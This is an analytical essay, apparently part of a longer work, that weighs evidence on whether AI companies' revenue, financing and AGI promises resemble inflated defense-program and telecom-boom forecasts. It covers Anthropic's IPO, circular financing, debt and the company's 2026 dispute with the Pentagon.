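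The evidence about Anthropic is firmer because it had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Customers therefore covered nearly all of its operating expenses. This matters because a company can always find buyers if it sells far enough below cost. OpenAI is a weaker example, since Forlini cites a projection that it will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026.

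OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's $17 billion are different kinds of number. Reported revenue is what a company actually earned over a stated period under accounting rules. Annualized revenue is a pace, which the company or an analyst works out from a shorter period:

annualized revenue = revenue in the period × 12 / months in the period

The period may be a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which it uses. A day or month with an unusually large order will make the pace look faster than it is. The choice makes a big difference for a fast-growing company, as Anthropic's figures show.

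| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annualized pace at the end of October 2026, as Sacra estimates it | $80 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four | $68 billion |
| Revenue earned in the 12 months to 30 September 2026 | $35 billion |
| Revenue earned in calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion |

All four figures can be accurate. The first is more than twice the third because sales rose so much during the year. Even $80 billion will be too low for the following 12 months if sales keep rising, but it will be too high if they fall, and most of the customers behind that figure are not obliged to stay for a year. The two companies are easier to compare over the same length of time. OpenAI's pace of $50 billion a year is about $12.5 billion a quarter, so by late 2026 it was probably selling less than Anthropic.

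### Who the buyers are

No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, though the five largest together accounted for about a quarter. By contrast, *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that two customers accounted for about 12 percent each in 2025. In the 12 months to September 2026, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and provided 74 percent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

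Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 of those pay at least $10 million. Half of the Fortune 500 pay at least $100,000. But Fried adds that these large companies spent less than 0.1 percent of their expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. At that level of spending, a company can easily keep an experiment going without being sure that it works. Some customers are also careless. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

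Repeat purchases are better evidence than first ones because the buyer has already tried the product. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. Fashion could explain why a business signs up for AI, but fashion alone is less likely to explain such a large increase in spending by businesses that had a year to evaluate the product.

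Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this came from distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. That would suggest that some of these customers also value the product, since few people would pay to copy a model that didn't work.

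Some of Anthropic's buyers are less independent of the company than they appear from its revenue figures. Nearly half of its first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power. But the businesses that buy Claude through those marketplaces still decide how much of it to use.

### The share sale and the size of a defense program

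Anthropic held its initial public offering in November 2026. It planned a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. By the next day, the company and some existing shareholders had sold about 980 million at $83. The sale raised more than $81.3 billion, a record, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026).

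Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its IPO for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Most of these investors are less able to examine a forecast than a professional fund is. US law gives them some protection by making companies liable to their investors for false statements in a prospectus. Officials who promote a weapon to Congress take no comparable risk.

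Anthropic's customers paid it about as much in three months as the Army spent on the whole Future Combat Systems program, which was $14 billion to $20 billion. In an average month of that quarter, they paid more than the little over $5 billion that the Pentagon spent on the entire Airborne Laser program. Anthropic's share sale raised about half of the $159 billion that the Army once expected Future Combat Systems to cost. These comparisons are rough because they are not adjusted for inflation and they compare a company's income with a government's spending.

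Far more people had to be persuaded to pay for frontier AI than for Future Combat Systems. That difference is a stronger argument than size, since both were enormous. The Army kept spending on Future Combat Systems, whatever the soldiers meant to use it might have thought, until one defense secretary stopped it. Anthropic's $17 billion came from millions of customers, most of whom could have spent less the following month.

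### From useful products to AGI

This record is strong evidence against the charge that AI companies' promises are empty, but much weaker evidence that AGI is near. Under Bayes' rule, sales support the claim that AGI will arrive within five years only if they are more probable under that claim than if AI remains a very useful tool that falls short of AGI. Businesses would buy a good coding assistant in either case, so the sales are about equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the odds hardly change. Extremely fast growth might favor AGI somewhat, depending on how well sales indicate capability.

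The pressure from customers and rivals also applies mainly to products already on sale. Customers can't try an AGI that doesn't exist yet and switch to a rival when it disappoints. In that respect, a promise of AGI resembles the Air Force's early promises about the Airborne Laser. Investors do stake money on the future, but they could earn a good return from coding and office software even if AGI never arrived, so buying shares doesn't commit them to a belief in AGI.

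It is reasonable, up to a point, to trust companies more about what comes next if they have already delivered useful products. But a company can sell a very good product and still be too optimistic about its own business a year ahead. OpenAI reached a billion users seven months later than it had hoped, and its annualized revenue in November was a fifth below its own expectations. The record of failed defense programs therefore deserves little weight in forecasts of whether businesses will keep buying AI, though it may deserve much more in predictions of the year AGI will arrive.

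## The case that markets inflate claims of their own

Some critics of the AI industry think its promises about AGI deserve the same suspicion as a weapons contractor's. In their view, people still make inflated forecasts under private funding, but different people believe them and pay for the mistake. A weapons contractor has to win over generals and members of Congress, while an AI company has to persuade venture capitalists, cloud companies, lenders and, since Anthropic's share sale, ordinary savers.

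### Why fundraising rewards large forecasts

Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail and make their money on a few enormous successes. A fund might value a young company as

value = p × V

where p is the chance of an enormous success and V is what the company would then be worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company has a 90 percent chance of being worth $50 billion. The formula gives $45 billion. A company trying to build AGI, with a 5 percent chance of being worth $10 trillion, comes out at $500 billion even if it is worthless in every other case. If its true chance is 1 percent, the right figure is $100 billion, and nobody has the evidence to tell 1 percent from 5.

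A founder therefore gains a great deal by describing a larger potential payoff. A fund that thinks AGI very unlikely can still reasonably buy the shares, because it may be able to sell them before anyone finds out whether AGI will arrive. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that venture capitalists openly encourage founders to overpromise because high expectations bring in more money.

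The winner's curse distorts private fundraising as well as weapons bids. A founder raising money often ends up with an investor who overestimated the company's value, since that investor will pay the most for the same stake. While the company is private, as OpenAI still is, people who think the price is absurdly high can do little except decline to invest.

Fear of missing out weakens scrutiny further. If investors expect the first company with AGI to take most of the market, they will worry that waiting for proof means arriving too late. They can also save time by copying each other. *Irrational Exuberance*, a consultancy's account in strategy+business of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, describes private equity investors who often trusted another investor's checks instead of doing their own. It also says that nobody was going to lose their job for investing in telecoms between 1996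 and 2000. The case for trusting markets assumes that many people judge a company separately, but funds that rely on the same check don't do so.

Executives also benefit from talking about AGI. It can raise the value of their shares, and it helps them recruit researchers who want to work on something historic. These incentives are a reason to discount what executives say, but they don't show that any particular forecast is false.

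### AGI as a sales message

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in a 2025 chapter on "AGI mythology" that the promise of imminent AGI is central to how AI companies pitch to investors. The companies improved their models largely by using more data and computing power, which is very expensive, and the promise keeps investors paying for the next increase.

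The institute also finds the promise of AGI unusually hard to argue with, because its promoters don't have to explain how it would solve social problems, as promoters of earlier technologies did. The chapter cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people aren't organized to solve climate change anyway. By that reasoning, building more data centers is the best hope, because AGI might solve the problem.

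The chapter's best evidence that companies were exaggerating is a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers published in March 2025. About 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But that result concerns only one route to AGI, and companies can change their methods. The chapter also calls existing models shallow, which was much harder to defend by the end of 2026.

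Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, offers a more general theory. He distinguishes ordinary hype, about a product that arrives fairly soon and can then be judged, from "deep hype," which promises a transformed civilization at some undefined date and can't be checked in the present. If people can't agree on what AGI is, its promoters can revise the promise after each disappointment, whereas a narrow technology such as a new form of insulin either works or fails. By this account, an AGI forecast is safer to make than the Air Force's forecast for the Airborne Laser, which set a date for shooting down a missile.

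This is a good description of how a false promise of AGI could last, but much weaker evidence that the promise is false. The paper works from selected statements by AI leaders and says that their dates often shift with funding cycles, but it doesn't compare the dates with the funding rounds. One of its own examples counts against this claim. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and few investors cared about AGI, its co-founder Shane Legg estimated a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. He gave the same estimate in 2023.

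The paper also treats warnings about AGI as part of the hype, since they make the technology sound powerful, and AI Now makes a similar point. Some warnings may well have helped sales, but if optimism and alarm both count as hype, hardly anything an AI executive could say about AGI would be evidence against the theory.

The clearest case of AGI as a commercial term comes from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a test that lawyers could apply. The Information reported in December 2024 that, by this test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors,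 about $100 billion in total (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the reported test for AGI had two requirements. The systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also produce the returns, though people often repeat the test as if it were only about money. Requiring both made it stricter than OpenAI's charter. It also protected Microsoft from an early announcement, which OpenAI had a reason to make because declaring AGI would have freed it from its partner. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking", but he also had the most to lose from one.

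The companies later changed the terms twice. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison thinks ended the clause. Another AGI condition may have replaced it. Part of Amazon's contribution to the $110 billion OpenAI raised in 2026 could reportedly depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI a "near-term thing" after that deal.

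Under the contracts, a declaration of AGI could be worth billions of dollars to the company making it, but that isn't evidence of how close the technology is. A company could earn $100 billion from ordinary office software, and a lab could build AGI and lose the profits to a cheaper rival. How much a company's claim to have reached AGI means depends on which definition it used and who had to agree.

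### Telecoms and the 100-day myth

In the late 1990s many people in telecommunications believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would grow by a factor of

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.5

each year. The true factor was about two. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, a paper he wrote around 2001 as a researcher at AT&T, estimated that traffic on the main American networks had roughly doubled each year since 1997.

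He also showed that anyone could have caught the error with simple arithmetic. People often quoted an even faster rate, a doubling every three months, which would have multiplied the known traffic at the end of 1994 almost 17 million times in six years. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users were online for less than an hour a day, with modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second.

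The claim had some basis, because traffic did grow that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996. Its later version seems to have come from UUNET, a large internet carrier that WorldCom acquired in 1996. In a 2010 message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko noted that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on their own network. Other people treated this as a fact about the whole internet. Odlyzko noted in another message that a US Department of Commerce white paper of April 1998 credited UUNET with the estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the fiber supply couldn't keep up with demand.

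Many of Level 3's competitors knew the story was false. Engineers who had worked at large networks told Odlyzko years later that they had been sure of this by the late 1990s. He collected their explanations for keeping quiet in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth mythes* (2010). Genuity, a smaller carrier, decided at a high level not to contradict the figure because people might conclude that Genuity was losing market share. Other engineers didn't want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. Some found the myth useful in fights over budgets, since expansion plans got little scrutiny while people believed the internet was growing explosively.

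AT&T's internet division told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded its managers that the figure was about twofold. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining on its rivals rather than falling behind. Many people at the meeting seemed disappointed, because they had believed in the rapid growth and because saying that AT&T was losing ground was a good way to get money from head office.

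This resembles the competition for funds inside the Pentagon, except that it took place in a private industry with many rivals. Odlyzko concluded that few people were lying, but many had incentives to keep the delusion going. The episode suggests that competitors may not expose false claims, because each would have looked weak by telling the truth. An AI company that publicly doubted AGI while its rivals promised it might also worry about looking weak.

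The investors' plans were as unrealistic as the traffic figure. The new local telephone companies in the United States together planned to win 20 times as much business as existed, strategy+business reports. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000, and attributes both to changes in technology and regulation that made the future very hard to forecast. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $107 billion in listed assets, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had also committed accounting fraud, so the traffic myth explains only part of its collapse.

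But demand was real throughout. Traffic doubled every year, which is extraordinary growth for almost any industry, and internet users got what they paid for. The companies went wrong by building for growth of more than tenfold a year.

### Watson Health and the customer who pays too soon

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then set out to sell the technology to hospitals. IBM's chief executive called health care the company's "moonshot", and the company spent about $4 billion buying firms that held medical data.

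MD Anderson, a large cancer center in Texas, was among the hospitals that bought from IBM. In 2012 it began working with the company on a system to advise doctors on treatment. A University of Texas audit found that the center had spent about $62 million on the project, including about $39 million paid to IBM. The center let the work lapse in 2016 without using the system to treat patients. The auditors examined purchasing and took no position on whether the technology worked, so the audit is stronger evidence of waste than of a bad product.

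IBM counted more than 200 hospitals and health organizations as users of a separate product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM's engineers and doctors at a New York cancer hospital had trained the system partly on a small number of invented patients, so its advice reflected those doctors' preferences more than evidence about results. In one case, which the hospital said was part of testing, it recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding for an invented patient who was already bleeding badly. IBM announced the sale of most of the business in January 2022, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

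Of the commercial precedents, this one most weakens the argument from sales. Well-informed customers spent substantial sums for years on a product that did much less than its maker had promised. This happened partly because hospital executives signed the contracts, while doctors used the product. The executives could enjoy the prestige of an AI partnership before the doctors had found out whether the advice was any good. A wrong answer about cancer treatment can also take months or years to show up.

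Frontier AI has some buyers like this, and an executive may buy thousands of subscriptions to impress a board. But a programmer who asks Claude for code usually knows within minutes whether it runs, and customers who pay by usage spend little on a tool nobody uses. The parallel is closer where buyers can't easily check the answer, as in medical advice or long-range planning.

### Driverless cars and the missed date

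Carmakers and technology companies made more precise promises about driverless cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully driverless cars in a ride service by 2021. General Motors planned to start a service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

None of this happened on time. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company they had jointly backed. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. A skeptic writing then could have added the driverless car to the list of inflated technologies.

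Yet Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, started carrying members of the public without a driver near Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service covered 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month in California alone, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which makes Waymo less impressive as a business than as a feat of engineering.

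The executives were wrong about dates, and most were wrong about what their own companies would achieve, but they were right that a car could drive itself around a city, as Waymo later showed. The missed dates were not proof that the technology was impossible. A demonstration on selected roads had made the remaining work look smaller than it was. AGI forecasts could fail in the same way. An AI system might do most of an office job within a year or two, then need another decade before it could safely work unsupervised.

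### Circular financing

AI companies' sales also draw suspicion because of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Telecom equipment makers had earlier done something similar by lending new phone companies the money to buy their equipment. strategy+business describes sales departments that overrode the colleagues responsible for checking whether the borrowers could repay. Lucent, one of the largest equipment makers, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that went bankrupt in 2001.

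Suppose an AI lab's customers pay it $4 billion a year, and it spends all its money on computing from one cloud company. The cloud company then buys $6 billion of the lab's shares.

| Billions of dollars in one year | Without the investment | With the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay the lab | 4 | 4 |
| The lab pays the cloud company | 4 | 10 |
| The cloud company pays the lab for shares | 0 | 6 |
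| Net cash the cloud company receives from the lab | 4 | 4 |

The cloud company's sales have risen from $4 billion to $10 billion, but it has received only shares, and no more cash, for running the extra computers. Anyone who uses its sales to measure public demand for AI will overestimate that demand. The lab's sales are $4 billion in both columns, because money from selling shares doesn't count as revenue.

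The deal may still make sense. If the lab uses the extra computing to build a better model, its customers might pay $12 billion the next year, and both companies would be better off.

Amazon and Anthropic have an arrangement of this kind, on a much larger scale. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023, added $5 billion in 2026 and may invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade.

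Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic sends every dollar back, at least $67 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon has to come from elsewhere. Some may come from other investors that are also suppliers. Google committed up to $40 billion in April, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, promised $10 billion in late 2025. But the commitment to Amazon averages a little over $10 billion a year, and Anthropic's customers paid it $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so by then their payments alone could have covered the annual amount.

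In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon also reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic. Most of it came from an increase in the stake's estimated value after new investors paid more for Anthropic's shares, rather than from Amazon's customers. If optimism about AGI raises Anthropic's share price, it also raises Amazon's reported profit, which gives Amazon an interest in that optimism.

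Circular financing can still affect a lab's sales indirectly, because investors' money lets the lab sell below cost. An investor might also buy the lab's products for its own staff, or fund startups that buy them. These effects are probably a bigger concern for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which comes much closer to covering its costs.

### Borrowing and computing commitments

Venture capitalists and cloud companies have provided much of the money for AI, but a growing share now comes from lenders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing was growing very quickly and was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank worried that these arrangements tie more of the financial system together, making trouble in one part more likely to spread.

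The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data center operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank also puts the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments, such as a guarantee to a separate company that builds and owns a data center, don't appear as debt in a company's main accounts. The Bank said they make it harder to judge whether a company could meet its future obligations, and that they could come under strain if expectations for AI revenue fell.

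Unlike venture capitalists, lenders have no reason to bet on an unlikely jackpot. If an AI company becomes worth $10 trillion, its shareholders get rich, but its lenders just get their money back with interest. Lenders ought to be more careful as a result, but many of them are pension funds and insurers that hold bonds from thousands of companies. The people whose savings they invest may bear part of the losses from an overoptimistic forecast they never heard.

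The AI labs' commitments to buy computing depend heavily on future growth. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments equal about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Paid evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. A year later OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion.

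Neither company can meet such bills from its present sales, so each has to grow quickly or keep raising money. That pushes both toward optimistic forecasts. A company with large fixed commitments can hardly announce that growth will probably slow, because its lenders and suppliers might then demand tougher terms when it could least afford them. The manager of a weapons program is in a similar position when next year's budget depends on confidence in the program, though AI companies also need actual sales to rise.

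### When prices are wrong and the technology works

Defenders of the AI industry can accept nearly all of this and still deny that AI is hollow. A bubble means investors have paid too much, which they can do even for something that works. They may be right about the product but wrong about when it will arrive or which company will profit from it.

Odlyzko shows how this happens with an example from the internet boom. Between 1996 and early 2001, traffic on a Swiss research network's link to the United States grew by 88 percent a year, while the link's capacity grew by 165 percent a year. Traffic therefore rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold. Users were sending far more data, but a smaller share of the link's capacity was in use. An investor who had counted on scarce capacity and high prices would have lost money even though demand grew every year.

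The Bank of England sees no contradiction either. In the same summary that warns about the financing, it says that AI investment has supported global growth and that frontier AI has continued to become more capable, especially in agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A year earlier, the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* quoted a speaker with a similar view, who said that AI could be the next technology to raise productivity across whole economies, even though some of the companies would lose. The speaker added that AI companies, unlike companies in the dot-com boom, had positive cash flows. The large cloud companies do have positive cash flows, but OpenAI does not.

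But if investors can be badly wrong about a technology that works, as this defense implies, they can also be badly wrong about one that doesn't, so the amount they have invested in AI is weak evidence that it works. Anyone who uses the defense has to rely on what customers do with the products and on direct tests of the models.

A fall in prices could also make AGI forecasts wrong even if the engineers behind them are right about the technology. The labs need new money every year to pay for computing. If investors and lenders withdrew, the labs would have to train smaller models or train them later, unless a supplier or a government rescued them. After the telecoms crash, the fiber stayed in the ground and other companies used it for decades. AI chips become outdated within several years, so a long break in funding would leave less for later companies to use.

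## The case that the government is still part of the market

The US government already funds AI research, buys AI products, holds back foreign competitors and can stop American companies from selling their models, so it may be misleading to call this market "private". No AI lab has needed a government rescue so far. If one did get rescued, taxpayers would bear losses that investors had agreed to bear, and frontier AI would look more like a weapons program.

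### Research money, chip controls and a shutdown

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses nuclear power as an example of how technologies with military uses have often developed. European academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the bomb, and private companies began to run power plants only after Congress passed a law in 1954. In AI, by contrast, companies have taken the lead while researchers are still finding out what the technology can do.

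The companies built on publicly funded work. In 1958 the US Navy sponsored the perceptron, an early neural network. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. In its first public demonstration, the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. That forecast was absurd, but today's frontier models are also neural networks, so the Navy had paid for an early version of a technology that later worked.

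The market alone therefore did not produce AI. But this history has little bearing on whether current claims are reliable, because Anthropic's customers can leave regardless of who paid for research in 1958.

Protection from foreign rivals matters more, since competition is supposed to help keep AI companies honest. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials justify these controls mainly on military grounds, but the controls also slow the American labs' main foreign competitors. CNAS wants the government to keep them, encourage other countries to buy American AI, and limit Chinese companies' access to the US market where their models pose a security risk. There may be good security reasons for these policies, but they would also leave a dissatisfied American business with fewer cheap alternatives, and the remaining sellers would mostly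 be companies that make similar claims about AGI.

The government showed its power as a regulator in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, which no single customer could have made it do. The department later lifted the restrictions and the models returned, but Anthropic warned investors that something similar could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

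### What the government buys

The government has mattered much less as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025).

The $200 million is a ceiling. The Pentagon has to pay only the funds it obligates, or legally commits, to a contract. Its June 2025 notice of OpenAI's agreement shows that it obligated about $2 million at the start, or 1 percent of the ceiling.

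The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which Biddle described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including combat, logistics and intelligence. The prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. The records also include later amendments and a contract for OpenAI's work on those networks. All four original agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information.

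Biddle concludes that the Pentagon expects AI companies to influence how it uses their technology. That relationship is closer than in an ordinary software sale, and it partly resembles Future Combat Systems, where Boeing helped run the program it was supplying. But a company can work closely with a customer without depending on that customer for revenue.

The best available count of federal AI spending comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. Its article *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* covers contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 and finds that agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, compared with $675 million in Brookings' 2024 count. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, also from Brookings, gives the 2024 figure as $355 million, but the 966 percent increase it reports is consistent only with $675 million.

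The same contracts have a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 percent of that potential value and 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The larger total includes money that agencies may never spend, so the obligations are a better measure of what the government has bought. Spread evenly over the 31 months, they come to

$7.2 billion × 12 / 31 ≈ $2.8 billion a year

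Suppose, unrealistically, that Anthropic and OpenAI had received every dollar of this. In late 2026 their sales were running at about $118 billion a year, taking four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's reported annual pace. The government's share would then be

2.8 / (68 + 50) ≈ 2.4 percent

This calculation compares older spending with newer sales, which makes the government look less important than it was at the time. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the investor platform Augment, puts Anthropic's first-quarter 2026 revenue at $4.8 billion. A customer paying $2.8 billion a year would have provided about 15 percent of that quarter's revenue.

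But the labs can't have received all the money, because federal AI spending also goes to consultants, data companies and traditional defense contractors. Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That would have been under $46 million of its $4.6 billion revenue in 2025.

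The figure may leave out some indirect sales, since the Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms and many contractors build it into what they sell to the government. Other labs may also depend on the government more than Anthropic does, particularly since the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026. Still, the contrast with a traditional defense supplier is large. Even SpaceX, which has many commercial customers, told its investors that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business.

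Government demand could grow a lot. If agencies spent the full $91.8 billion over five years, that would be about $18 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A lab whose commercial sales had stalled would care about a customer of that size.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which tested how much its other customers protected it.

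The relationship had gone fairly well until then. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

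On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The judge later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security instead of a threat to it.

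Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. The Pentagon sent formal notice in early March that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It had never before given an American company that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, but also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

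Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon argued the military could not rely on a company that might withdraw its product at any time because of its "ideological" views. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but thinks a company creates too much uncertainty by supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the government could simply have stopped buying Claude without imposing a damaging label.

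Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The judge found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon deployed it. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

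On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. It held that the defense secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

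Anthropic told the appeals court in March that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Any such losses are hard to find in its total sales, which more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cautions that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report only their net share of a sale, but this affects the size of the figures more than their growth. Anthropic also completed its November share sale while the Pentagon's designation was still in force.

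Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. It warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But a company that sold only to the Pentagon would probably have had to accept its terms or close.

Having other customers also made it easier for Anthropic to be candid. It told a military buyer that its product was not good enough for a particular military task, nearly the reverse of how the backers of the Airborne Laser behaved. The admission put less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at risk, though ethical commitments and concern for its reputation may also have mattered.

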